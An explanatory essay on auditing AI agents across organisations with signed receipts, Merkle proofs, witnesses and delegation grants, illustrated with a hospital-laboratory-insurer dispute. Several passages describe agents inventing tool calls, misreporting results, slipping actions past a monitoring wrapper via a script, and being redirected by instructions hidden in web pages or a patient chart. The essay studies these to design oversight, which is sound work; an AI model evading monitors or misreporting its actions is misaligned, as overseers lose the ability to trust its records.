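# Federated verifiability: auditing AI agents across organisations with signed evidence instead of raw logs

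## The proposal and the cryptography it relies on

Federated verifiability is a proposal for auditing AI agents run by different organisations. An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, planning, calling software tools and acting on the results. When agents from different organisations interact, each organisation records its own side, so nobody holds the whole record. The organisations would exchange signed evidence about what their agents did, and each would keep its full logs in-house.

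*A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents a checking program built around a healthcare workflow and intended for later disputes. In this workflow, a doctor opens a file, the hospital's agent orders a laboratory test, the laboratory's agent returns a result, and an insurer's agent receives the claim for payment. Months later, the insurer might contest the claim because it suspects that the laboratory never produced a result, that the result belongs to another patient, or that the hospital filed the claim before any result existed. Each of the three organisations knows part of the answer. Each is the deployer of one agent, meaning that it runs the agent and answers for it, and each has a raw interaction log.

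Raw logs can contain a lot of sensitive information. The draft data format in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers session details, messages, tool calls, the model's reasoning traces and system events. The hospital's log would include the patient's name and every chart entry the agent read before it chose the test. The laboratory's log would show its prices and working methods, and probably traces of other customers' orders. The insurer's log would contain the rules its agent uses to approve or refuse claims, which are a trade secret and could help someone file a false claim. All three logs would also describe internal tools, instructions and access rights, which would be useful to an attacker.

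The owners therefore have good reasons to refuse to share their logs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that data can cross to another organisation without the customer consent or confidentiality terms that came with it, and that the sender cannot then take it back. But they also describe what happens when records are not shared, a "broken attribution chain" in which each organisation keeps its own records and nobody can join them to reconstruct what happened. Relying on one party's log does little to solve this, because that party may have altered it, as Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) point out in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, or may no longer have it when a dispute arises.

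### One sentence of future work

The term "federated verifiability" comes from *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, December 2025), a paper about monitoring agents with signed records. All of its tests ran on a single machine. As future work, Gupta proposes exploring federated verifiability, in which "agents deployed across different organizations share signed evidence instead of raw interaction logs", to preserve privacy and "cross-domain consistency".

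That sentence is the entire original proposal. Gupta gives no protocol for the exchange and reports no experiment with a second organisation. The paper also does not define cross-domain consistency, which has at least two natural readings. It could mean that the hospital's and the laboratory's records agree about the same event, or that both organisations apply the same rules when they check evidence. The first reading fits a disputed claim better, since shared rules help little if the two records contradict each other.

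Several 2026 works build parts of the idea, mostly under other names. *Notarized Agents* (2026) cites Gupta's paper and describes a design in which the receiving side signs the record of an action. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation keeps its own signed log, stores the details of every action only in scrambled form, and gives the others only the public keys they need for checking. Reid and colleagues recommend a "federated audit infrastructure" in which each organisation signs its own log segments and a shared identity system links them.

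"Federated" has a different meaning here from its two established uses in computing. In federated learning, organisations train a model together by exchanging model updates while keeping their training data where it is. This improves the model but does not record what any agent did. Federated login lets one organisation accept another's confirmation that a user has signed in, as when a website admits people through their Google accounts. It establishes who the user is but does not cover what they do afterwards.

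One central log would be simpler. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, analyse such a case, also from medicine, in which a central monitor controls access to patient records. To allow for emergencies, the monitor accepts exceptional requests, such as a doctor opening the file of a colleague's patient, but it acts only on signed requests and logs them all. The signatures in the log then show who broke the rules. This works because everyone trusts the monitor and it sees every request. The hospital, the laboratory and the insurer have no such monitor, and to create one they would have to give it the content they will not give each other. A shared log of short fingerprints is easier to accept. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared, tamper-evident log alongside the records that each participant signs, and this log need not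 contain readable content.

### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Alshammari and Bahsi use, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in a laboratory result gives a completely different one. Everything below assumes that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. It also assumes that both sides hash exactly the same bytes. Two programs may write out the same record with its fields in a different order, so Alshammari and Bahsi sort the field names and standardise the punctuation before hashing.

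A hash can also serve as a commitment, a value that fixes hidden data now so that its owner can reveal it later and others can check it. The laboratory hashes its result together with a long random number and gives the insurer only the hash. Months later, it reveals the result and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the laboratory has not switched results. Medical results are often short and guessable, so without the random number the insurer could hash "positive" and "negative" and see which one matched.

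A digital signature ties data to a key. The laboratory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It can then use the private key to add a signature to any record, which Reid and colleagues describe as something only the key's holder can produce but anyone can verify. If someone changes the record after it is signed, the check fails.

A receipt combines hashes and a signature into a signed record of one agent action, usually holding hashes of the content rather than the content itself. The entries in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* contain the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool, and a hash of the arguments passed to the tool. An acknowledgement is a receipt that an organisation signs for a message it received. If the hospital acknowledges the laboratory's result, both organisations have signed for the same event.

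Receipts on their own are loose sheets, and a deployer could quietly drop one. A hash chain binds them in order. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

h(1) = H(record 1), and h(i) = H(record i ‖ h(i−1)) for every later record,

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Suppose the laboratory alters record 5. The hash of entry 5 changes, so entry 6 no longer matches it, and repairing entry 6 spoils entry 7. The damage runs to the end of the chain, and anyone who wrote down the latest hash beforehand can detect it. If nobody outside the laboratory wrote it down, however, the laboratory can simply rebuild the chain and sign it afresh.

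Chains are also inefficient when an outsider needs to verify a single record. To connect the first of 1,200 records to the latest hash, the outsider needs data from each of the 1,199 entries after it.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing records in pairs. The version in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, works as follows. Hash each record to get a leaf. Hash two neighbouring leaves together to get the node above them, then hash neighbouring nodes together, and go on until a single hash is left, the root. With seven records, numbered from 0, the tree looks like this:

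```
                  root
               /        \
          N0-3            N4-6
         /    \          /    \
      N0-1    N2-3    N4-5     L6
      /  \    /  \    /  \
     L0  L1  L2  L3  L4  L5
```

L3 is the hash of record 3, N2-3 is the hash of L2 and L3 together, and so on up the tree. When the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number (four, here) and the right branch takes the rest. The program puts a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without the different prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

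Changing any record changes the root, as in a chain, but a tree makes it easier to show that one record belongs. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the log's owner supplies three hashes, L2, N0-1 and N4-6, which together are called an inclusion proof. The checker hashes record 3 to get L3, combines it with L2 to get N2-3, combines that with N0-1 to get N0-3, and combines that with N4-6 to get a root. If this root matches the one the checker already trusts, record 3 is in the log. Record 6 sits higher in the tree, so its proof needs only two hashes.

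If the laboratory's log holds 1,200 records, the left branch holds the first 1,024, the largest power of two below 1,200, in ten even levels. An inclusion proof for one of these records needs ten hashes from within the branch and one for the right branch. These 11 hashes are the most any record in the log needs, and at 32 bytes each they take up 352 bytes. The next 128 records need nine hashes each, the 32 after those need eight, and the last 16 need seven. Proofs grow slowly as the log grows, so a log of a million records needs at most 20 hashes per proof. The checker learns the record's position and the log's length but sees only hashes, not any other record.

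A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged, so a checker can tell whether the owner rewrote old records while adding new ones. Suppose someone noted the root, N0-3, when the log in the diagram held four records. Once the log has seven records, the owner supplies only N4-6, and the checker confirms that N0-3 and N4-6 together hash to the new root. Other sizes can require more hashes. Growth from three records to seven takes four (L2, L3, N0-1 and N4-6). The checker rebuilds the old root from N0-1 and L2, then uses all four hashes to build the new one.

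Laurie and colleagues put the maximum number of hashes at log₂ n, rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of records in the later log. For 1,200 records that is 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. Going from 1,000 records to 1,200 takes nine. Six rebuild the old root, because 1,000 is the sum of six powers of two (512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8), and three cover the new records.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

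All these proofs end in a comparison with a root, so the checker needs a root that the log's owner cannot later disown. This root comes from a checkpoint, a signed summary of the whole log at one moment that normally contains the root and the number of records. A sample checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a specification used with public logs, covers 20,852,163 records but contains only the log's name, that number, the root, and two signatures.

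One of those signatures comes from the log and the other from a witness. A draft specification published through the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that receives checkpoints, checks that they are consistent with earlier ones from the same log, and keeps or countersigns them. A witness does not need to read any records. It is there to catch a split view, in which a log's owner shows one version of the log to the hospital and another to the insurer, and each version is valid when checked alone.

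Suppose the disputed laboratory result is record 730 of 1,200. The laboratory can keep the other 1,199 records in-house and package the receipt for that result with an inclusion proof of 11 hashes, the checkpoint, and a witness's signature on the checkpoint. This package is called an evidence bundle, and Alshammari and Bahsi design theirs so that a reviewer can check it offline, with none of the original systems running. The verifier, the person or program doing the checking, first checks the laboratory's signature on the receipt. It then combines the receipt's hash with the 11 others in turn to compute a root, compares that root with the one in the checkpoint, and checks the checkpoint's two signatures. If the insurer already has the result, the verifier can also hash it and compare that hash with the one in the receipt.

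### Verifiability and accountability

Cryptographers distinguish verifiability, the ability to check a claim, from accountability, the ability to identify the party at fault. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) defined both in *Accountability*, applied the definitions to contract signing, voting and auctions, and proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability.

Küsters and Müller (2017), in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems*, restate the definitions using a judge, possibly just a program, that examines what a run of the protocol leaves behind and accepts or rejects the run. The goal, γ, is the set of runs that went as they should. In the hospital case, it might contain the runs in which the insurer paid only for a test that the hospital ordered and the laboratory performed. The protocol is verifiable with tolerance δ if, whatever a cheat does, the probability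 that a run falls outside γ and the judge still accepts it is at most δ plus a negligible amount. A tolerance of zero would be ideal but is rarely possible. In elections, some voters never check their ballots, so a little manipulation can go unnoticed, as it can when an insurer audits only a sample of its claims.

Accountability requires the judge to identify who misbehaved. Suppose the insurer paid for a test that nobody performed. The judge might be able to conclude only that the hospital, the laboratory or the insurer misbehaved. Küsters and Müller consider this kind of verdict too weak for practical purposes, because no individual party has to face any consequence. They ask for at least what they call individual accountability, in which the judge singles out one party that did misbehave whenever the goal fails. The judge must also be fair, meaning that it makes a false accusation only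 with negligible probability.

Künnemann and colleagues go further and require the judge to identify every party, or group of parties, whose misconduct was enough to cause the violation. If a false claim required the hospital to forge an order and the laboratory to forge a result, the judge must name the two as a pair. The judge does not have to find everyone who broke the rules, because two dishonest parties can share a secret without leaving anything a judge could see.

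Gupta calls the proposal "federated verifiability", but an insurer deciding whom to ask for its money back needs more than verifiable evidence. Most of the hard questions about signed evidence concern how to get from verifying it to deciding who should repay the insurer.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for federated verifiability runs as follows.

1. Receipts record what happened. If the laboratory's receipt describes a result that its agent returned, then the agent did return that result, at about the stated time.
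2. Keys identify the responsible organisation. A valid signature under the laboratory's key means that the laboratory answers for the record, including what its agent did on its own initiative.
3. A verifier can join evidence from several organisations and decide a claim with it. The order, the result and the claim come from three different logs, and the verifier can establish that they concern the same patient's case and that each depends on the one before.
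4. The evidence is complete and the same for everyone. No organisation has left out an inconvenient record, and the hospital, the laboratory and the insurer have all seen the same version of each log.
5. The evidence reveals less than the logs would, yet enough for the audit. The insurer can settle its doubts about the claim without reading the patient's chart or learning how the laboratory works.

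If all five premises hold, a verifier can decide the insurer's dispute and name the organisation at fault without opening any of the three logs. The verifier can check the claim if the receipts are true, fit together and include every relevant event. Accountability also depends on the keys, because the insurer's dispute stays unresolved if the verifier cannot trace a falsehood to anyone. The premise about disclosure is needed because the organisations could exchange raw logs without the cryptography if signed evidence revealed just as much, and the audit would fail, even with sound signatures, if the evidence revealed too little. This premise is also in some tension with completeness, since every receipt the hospital adds to complete its account reveals a little more about its business to the other two organisations.

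## What a signed receipt proves about an agent's action

The first premise is that receipts record what happened. The receipt in Gupta's paper is a good first test of this, since organisations would exchange something like it under the proposal.

### One tool call, one receipt

In Gupta's design, the deployer first writes an intent specification, a structured file that sets out what the agent is for, what it must not do, and which actions need extra checks. A wrapper sits between the agent and its tools, and every tool call should go through it.

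Suppose the laboratory's agent looks up a finished test in the laboratory's database. The wrapper takes the agent's request, hashes it and passes it to the database. When the answer comes back, the wrapper hashes that as well. It then sends both hashes, an identifier, the name of the tool and the time to a local service that Gupta calls the Verifier Stack, which holds a private key and signs them. The finished receipt has six fields:

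```
id            730
tool          results_db.lookup
args_hash     hash of {"sample":"S-4471","test":"potassium"}
result_hash   hash of {"unit":"mmol/L","value":4.1}
time          2026-03-02T10:14:07Z
signature     the Verifier Stack's signature on the fields above
```

A real receipt would contain only the hashes, not the text in braces. It goes into a log, where "audit agents" read it. Some are simple rule checkers and others are small language models. Together they estimate the probability that the agent is still following its intent specification. If the estimate drops too low, the system can require an explanation from the agent and sign that too, block the agent's tools, or pause the agent.

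The receipt omits several details an insurer would want: the identities of the agent, the deployer and the patient, and the version of the intent specification that applied at the time.

Gupta also writes that the agent cannot act undetected, because the Verifier Stack immediately rejects any action that lacks a receipt. This is hard to reconcile with the order of the steps, since the Verifier Stack receives nothing to sign until the database has answered. It can then refuse to sign, but it cannot prevent the lookup. To stop a call, the wrapper would have to request approval beforehand, and Gupta does not describe such a step.

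### Gupta's experiment

Gupta tested the system in 150 episodes, with agents built on fairly small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) that could search, run code and edit files. Everything ran on one computer, so a single organisation controlled every part. The paper compares the full system with a simple log monitor and with no verifier at all. Unfortunately, its results table and its text disagree about how well the full system did:

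| Measure | Results table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect misbehaviour | 11.9 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| Cut in detection time compared with the log monitor | About 45% (from 21.8 seconds) | 12.4% |
| False positives | 9% | Under 7% |
| Time from detection to remedy | 9.2 seconds | About 6 seconds |
| Attribution confidence, log monitor to full system | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.85 |

Rounding can't explain the discrepancy in detection time. The 12.4% figure would be right only if the log monitor had taken about 13.6 seconds.

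Other figures are odd too. Gupta defines attribution confidence as the share of episodes in which the signed receipts were enough to reconstruct the agent's actions perfectly. Yet the set-up with no verifier, which presumably produced no signed receipts, scores 0.62. Removing the signing layer from the full system lowers its overall score by 0.17, to 0.55, which is worse than the 0.58 for having no verifier. Gupta gives no formula for the overall score and does not describe the misbehaviour in the test episodes, say how many episodes each set-up ran, or report how much the results varied.

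Gupta also cites two papers that don't appear in searches of the arXiv preprint server, a 2024 conference paper on verifiable language model systems by Feng, Lin and Zhu, and a 2023 preprint on provable oversight by Pan and Liu. *VeriLLM* (2025) does appear and shares its name with the conference paper, but it is a different work, about checking that a decentralised network ran a language model correctly.

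The design of the receipt is therefore the safest thing to take from Gupta's paper. In both the table and the text, the full system detected misbehaviour in about 12 seconds and was faster than the log monitor, but how much faster is unclear. The results cover only a misbehaving agent inside an honest organisation. Gupta reports no trial in which a tool returned false data or a deployer forged a receipt. An attribution confidence of 0.85 means that in about one episode in seven the receipts were not enough to reconstruct what the agent had done, even though one machine had handled everything.

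### Four claims about one receipt

An insurer with a valid receipt from the laboratory might conclude that a particular key signed these bytes, that nobody has changed them since, that the action took place, and that the action was proper. These claims need very different amounts of support.

Checking the signature shows that the key signed the bytes, provided the insurer has the right public key and the right bytes. Both conditions are easy to get wrong. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, a draft receipt format also known as Acta, Farley (2026) tells checkers not to trust a public key just because it comes inside the receipt, since a forger can insert their own. The April version of the draft also gave conflicting rules about which bytes to sign. Under one section, programs had to sign the standardised text of the receipt, and under another, a hash of that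 text. A program that followed one section would have rejected honest receipts from a program that followed the other. Two readers reported problems with these rules, and the August revision resolves the conflict.

A valid signature also shows that nobody has changed the bytes since it was made, but it does not show that the lookup took place. Anyone can make up a potassium value, hash it and sign the hash, and the hash of an invented value looks just like the hash of a database's answer. In the August revision, Farley makes this point about the supporting evidence that a signer can attach to a receipt, saying that the signature proves only that the signer asserted it.

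The same goes for the time, which matters if the insurer suspects that the hospital filed its claim before any result existed. The laboratory could sign a receipt today and date it 2 March. In the design in *Notarized Agents*, signers submit their receipts to a public log, which adds its own time, and checkers use the log's time to decide whether a key was still valid. This limits backdating, because the receipt must have existed by the time the log recorded it. It does not show that the lookup happened on the receipt's date, but if a receipt dated 2 March reached the log in June, the gap would be a reason to question that date.

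A receipt is even less help in deciding whether the action was proper. The insurer can see from the tool's name whether the agent used something forbidden, but little else. Gupta's audit agents try to judge whether an action fits the agent's purpose by reading the agent's outputs and explanations as well as its receipts. An outside organisation that receives only hashes cannot repeat that check. Acta receipts can include a hash of the rules that the deployer applied, and if the deployer publishes those rules, an outsider can confirm which ones the receipt refers to. But the rules might be bad, and the hospital's agent could order an unnecessary test without breaking any of them.

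### Permission, execution and effect

Gupta's receipt is for a tool call that has finished. Other formats record different moments, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Every Acta receipt has a signature and a payload, which always contains the receipt's type, the time and an identifier for the signer. The main type records an access decision. In the April version, it also includes the tool's name and whether the call was allowed, denied or rate-limited. Hashes of the tool's input and output are optional, whereas Gupta requires both. An Acta receipt for the laboratory's lookup might therefore show only that the agent had permission to use the lookup tool at 10:14, and contain nothing about sample S-4471.

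It would not show that the lookup happened, either. The August revision states that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance", and that evidence of performance requires a second receipt, issued after the tool has finished. The revision defines six types of receipt but none for the result of a tool call, so deployers would have to define their own.

The draft also warrants some caution because Farley submitted it to the IETF as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and the IETF's standard notice says to cite them only as work in progress.

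Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an experimental protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, separates four kinds of record:

- A Decision record reports a ruling, such as the hospital's approval of a blood test.
- A Control record reports that someone sent or received the instruction. The hospital can report that it sent the order, but only the laboratory can report that it arrived.
- An Execution record is the laboratory's report that it ran the test, tried and failed, or held it back.
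- An Effect record reports what someone observed afterwards, such as a new result in the patient's chart.

None of these records implies the next. The Control and Execution records each contain a hash of the action, so a checker can tell whether the test the laboratory reports running is the one the hospital authorised. If there is no Execution record, the checker lists it as missing and draws no conclusion about whether the test took place. An Effect record also states whether the observer was independent of whoever carried out the action, but the checker does not have to accept this claim.

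Abak grades the records separately, on three levels. A Core record has the right format and consistent hashes, which a forger can easily produce. An Authenticated record also carries a valid signature from a key that the checker already accepts. For a Witnessed record, an independent party has also signed the latest hash in the chain, which shows that the chain is recent and that nobody has removed records from its end, up to the point the witness saw.

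Even a Witnessed record can be false. Abak writes that "evidence is not truth" and that anyone with a valid key can produce a correctly signed false report. AIREP states this limit more openly than Gupta's paper, which describes its receipts as proof of what the agent actually executed.

AIREP is still at an early stage. Outside the project, Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that produces records in an older version, and found that the specification was ambiguous about which bytes to sign. Joel Hillier wrote a checker for the current version that matched the expected verdict in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the one mismatch to a mistake in the expected verdicts. So far, no outside producer and outside checker have worked together on the same version.

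### Who holds the key

A signature shows only what the signer asserted, so how much a receipt proves depends largely on who signed it. The obvious candidates are the agent, a gateway run by the deployer (such as Gupta's wrapper and Verifier Stack), and the owner of the tool that the agent calls.

The agent is the weakest choice of signer, because anyone who takes control of it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, also controls its records. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package with a related weakness. The package runs inside the agent and writes each action into a hash chain. Anyone can check the chain without a key, so the check does not show who wrote the file.

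A separate program can hold the signing key so that the language model has no access to it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) gives the key to the runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The model can still falsely claim that it searched the user's email, but it cannot produce a receipt for the search. Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of misreported counts. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of falsehood occur equally often in the test, so the overall rate should equal the average of their individual rates, which is 87%.

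These receipts work well enough inside one system, but they would be useless to the insurer. Basu signs them with HMAC, a method in which the same secret key both makes and checks the signature. If the laboratory gave the insurer the key to check receipts, the insurer could also forge them. Receipts that cross organisations need to be signed with a private key and checked with a public one, as Gupta and Farley's are.

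A gateway with the right kind of key protects the laboratory from its own agent, but the laboratory can still deceive the insurer because it runs the gateway and can make it sign anything. *CATP* (2026), which covers receipts for authorising agents' actions on a local machine, acknowledges this limit. Its receipts connect a decision to the log entry that recorded it, but they cannot independently prove that the machine was honest or that it did things in the recorded order.

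*Notarized Agents* proposes that the tool's owner hold the signing key instead. The service that receives the agent's call signs a receipt that records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. Neither the agent nor its deployer can forge this receipt, because neither has the service's key. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, and the finished receipt was 467 bytes long. Getting services to issue receipts is harder, and the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

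This design is an improvement, but its benefit in the hospital case is limited. The laboratory owns the database that its agent consults, so the "tool's owner" and the deployer are the same organisation, and a signature from the database adds nothing. Outside signatures are available only where an action crosses from one organisation to another, as when the hospital's agent sends an order to the laboratory. Auditors must still rely on the laboratory's own account of what happens inside it.

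Even at the border, the receiver may not be neutral. *Notarized Agents* mainly addresses owners who want to know what their agents did on someone else's computers, and for them an outside service is a useful witness. But the insurer's dispute is partly with the laboratory, which is the receiver of the hospital's order. The laboratory could sign a receipt for an order that never came in order to get paid for a test it never ran. The obvious remedy is for both sides to sign, so that both organisations would have to cooperate to produce a false record. *Notarized Agents* mentions an existing project, Signet, in which the server that provides a tool signs its responses with its own key.

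### When receipts mislead

The choice of signer determines which kinds of error and fraud can go undetected even when a receipt is valid. In this table, the tool's owner and the deployer are different organisations.

| What goes wrong | The agent signs | The deployer's gateway signs | The tool's owner signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a tool call | Valid but false receipt | No receipt | No receipt |
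| The tool returns false data | Valid receipt for false data | Valid receipt for false data | Valid receipt for false data, signed by the party that supplied it |
| The deployer invents an action | Valid but false receipt | Valid but false receipt | No receipt, unless the owner colludes |
| The agent bypasses the wrapper | No receipt | No receipt | Receipt, if the action reaches the tool |

Suppose someone at the laboratory has filed another patient's potassium value under sample S-4471. The database returns the wrong value, the wrapper hashes it, and the receipt is accurate in every field. The first premise is still strictly true, because the agent did return the result that the receipt describes. But the insurer wanted to know whether the result belonged to the right patient, which the receipt cannot show.

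Basu notes that tool receipts do not protect against tools that return wrong data. In Basu's tests, claims that the system rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from such tools. The figure is a poor guide to how often tools would cause errors elsewhere, because Basu wrote the scenarios and could decide how reliable the tools were.

Suppose the laboratory never ran the test. It invents a plausible potassium value, hashes it and has its gateway sign the receipt. If the insurer later asks for the result, the laboratory hands over the invented value and the hashes match. Gupta argues that nobody can inject a fake receipt without the signing key, but this doesn't prevent the laboratory from faking one, because it has the key.

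More subtly, the laboratory could run one test, sign two receipts for it and bill for two tests. *Notarized Agents* treats receipts as duplicates if they match in the key, the agent's authorisation, the type of action, both hashes and the time to the nearest second. But the signer fills in the time, so a dishonest laboratory could date the second receipt a minute later, and it would count as a separate event.

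Bypassing the wrapper can be easier than Gupta's description suggests, especially for an agent that can run code, as those in Gupta's experiment could. Suppose the hospital's agent writes a short script that sends a claim to the insurer and runs it with its code tool. The wrapper signs a receipt for the call to the code tool but no separate receipt for the claim. The hash of the tool's input covers the script, so an auditor who obtained the script could find the claim in it, but another organisation that received only the receipt would have no reason to ask for the script.

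Basu has the same problem with agents whose internal tool calls the runtime does not control. The system cannot issue receipts for those calls, so it checks the agent's final answer in other ways, such as visiting the web pages it cites. In tests, this caught 78.4% of invented sources.

In the hospital's case, the insurer would at least have its own record of the claim it received. If the script had only copied patient data to another folder, nobody outside the hospital would have seen it. Actions that leave no receipt are a problem for the premise that the receipts are complete.

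### Holding a signer to a false receipt

A signed falsehood still binds whoever signed it, which is a good reply to much of this. The laboratory can change its account whenever new facts come to light, until it gives the insurer a signed receipt for a result at 10:14 on 2 March. If the courier's records later show that the blood sample arrived on 3 March, the laboratory cannot quietly correct its log. The insurer has proof that the laboratory's key signed something untrue, and can use it to demand the money back. This is the individual accountability that Küsters and Müller ask for.

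The reply is strongest against the invented test, where the laboratory signed a specific false statement. Even there, the insurer needs the courier's records or similar evidence to expose the lie. The receipt commits the laboratory to its statement but doesn't show that the statement is false, so a lie that leaves no trace elsewhere will go undetected.

A signed receipt is weaker evidence when the database returns another patient's value. The laboratory's gateway signed for what the database returned, so its signature is accurate even though the value belongs to the wrong patient. If an outside company had supplied the data and signed for it, the insurer could hold that company to what it signed. If an action bypassed the wrapper, nobody signed for it, so the insurer has no signer to hold accountable.

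A signer can also limit its commitment by signing a weaker claim. An Acta receipt recording that a lookup was allowed commits the laboratory only to having given permission, and would still be true if the lookup never ran. Organisations that want to use receipts as evidence against each other should therefore insist on receipts for completed actions, with hashes of the input and output.

The first premise is too strong, because a receipt proves only what its signer said happened. Other evidence has to show whether it did happen. A signed account that can't be changed later is still useful to the insurer, as long as the laboratory can't disown it by claiming that someone stole the key or that the agent acted without authority.

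## Whose agent acted, and with what authority

The second premise, that keys identify the responsible organisation, is meant to stop the laboratory from blaming a false receipt on a stolen key or on its own agent.

However, a valid signature ties the receipt only to a public key, which is just a long number. The insurer still has to establish that the key belongs to the laboratory.

### From a signature to an organisation

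Suppose the insurer holds the receipt for the potassium result, signed on 2 March. Its verifier would go through these steps:

1. Check the signature against the public key that comes with the receipt.
2. Hash the public key to get the agent's identifier. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* the identifier is simply this hash, so nobody can choose one freely.
3. Find the agent's certificate, a signed statement that this identifier belongs to an agent of the laboratory.
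4. Check that the certificate comes from the laboratory's own certificate authority, the service that issues its certificates, using a public key for that authority that the insurer already has.
5. Check that the certificate was in force on 2 March and that the laboratory had not revoked it by then.

The authority that issues a certificate must belong to the organisation named in it. The insurer may trust the hospital to certify the hospital's own agents, but it should reject a certificate from the hospital for one of the laboratory's agents.

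All of this depends on the insurer having the laboratory's real authority key. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions before they run, requires organisations to share the first key through a separate channel they know to be authentic. If an attacker substitutes a key at that point, the victim will then check everything against the wrong authority. The insurer and the laboratory presumably have a contract, so they could exchange keys when they sign it.

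The last step concerns the certificate's status on 2 March, and this date is easy to get wrong. The certificate may have expired for innocent reasons by the time of the dispute, so an auditor needs a dated record of whether it was valid on 2 March. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions as they happen, never relies on a stored finding that a credential was valid. This is sensible for a live request, because someone may have revoked the credential a minute ago.

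The laboratory can certify its own agents because the insurer wants the laboratory to vouch for them and isn't seeking an independent opinion. If the laboratory's certifying authority is careless, only the laboratory is responsible for the result.

A key also doesn't have to identify a single agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model, of an agent configured to use it, of a running process, and of whoever delegated authority to it. One configured agent can run as thousands of processes. The paper also cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If the laboratory's agents shared a signing key, the insurer could still trace a receipt to the laboratory, which is enough for the second premise. But the laboratory could not tell from the signature which agent was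 at fault.

### Grants that can only narrow

A certificate shows whose agent signed, but not what the agent had permission to do. For that, organisations can use grants, which are signed statements of what the holder may do. If the holder may pass on some of its authority, it signs a further grant, and the grants form a delegation chain. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the usual rule:

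scope(grant i+1) ⊆ scope(grant i).

A grant may permit only what the grant before it permits. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this rule separately to purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations. It also limits how many more times a holder may pass authority on, and this limit must fall with every grant.

In the insurer's case, the hospital might give its agent authority over tests for one patient, and the agent might pass part of it to the laboratory's agent:

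| | Grant 1: hospital to its agent | Grant 2: hospital's agent to laboratory's agent | A version of grant 2 that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Case 88 | Case 88 | Case 88 |
| Tests | Potassium, sodium, glucose | Potassium | Potassium, genetic panel |
| Highest price | $200 | $40 | $190 |
| Results may go to | Hospital, insurer | Hospital | Hospital |
| Expires | 31 March | 5 March | 5 March |
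| Further grants | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the insurer receives a claim for the potassium test, its verifier first checks the hospital agent's signature on grant 2, compares every row of that grant with grant 1, and then checks the hospital's signature on grant 1. It also confirms that neither grant had expired or been revoked by 2 March. Everything in grant 2 lies within grant 1, so the laboratory's agent had authority to run the test.

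The other version of grant 2 fails because the hospital never gave its agent authority over genetic tests, even though the price is under $200 and the signatures are valid. If the laboratory runs the panel anyway and the insurer pays for it, the hospital's agent signed a grant it had no right to give, and the laboratory did not check it. If the rules require that check, a judge of the kind that Künnemann and colleagues describe would name the hospital and the laboratory as a pair. Whether the hospital must pay for its agent's unauthorised order depends on a contract or the law, not on the chain.

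*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that a chain of this kind can't end with more authority than it began with, because each step can only remove permissions or add obligations. The proof assumes that a program checks every step before the agent acts. The paper also cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which ran such checks on 5,400 generated chains and took only about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

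Narrowing can also cover human oversight. In *Mandato* (2026), if the hospital requires a person to confirm each order, its agent cannot pass on permission to order without confirmation.

Designs differ in how they handle revocation. Suppose the hospital cancelled grant 1 on 1 March. Grant 2 still has a valid signature and has not expired, but it no longer has any authority behind it. *AGENTCAP* would catch this because it checks for revocation at every step. Zhou's (2026) algorithm in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* checks signatures and limits along the whole chain, but checks only the acting agent's certificate for revocation, so it would miss a cancellation higher up.

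Someone who steals the laboratory agent's key could also create a false link by signing a record that names the hospital's agent as the source of an order it never gave. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares how three record formats handle this situation. Two accept the false record because they require only the receiver's signature on a link, while the third rejects it because it also requires the sender's.

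Narrowing a grant does not prevent misuse within its limits. For example, an instruction hidden in the patient's chart could lead the hospital's agent to order an unnecessary potassium test.

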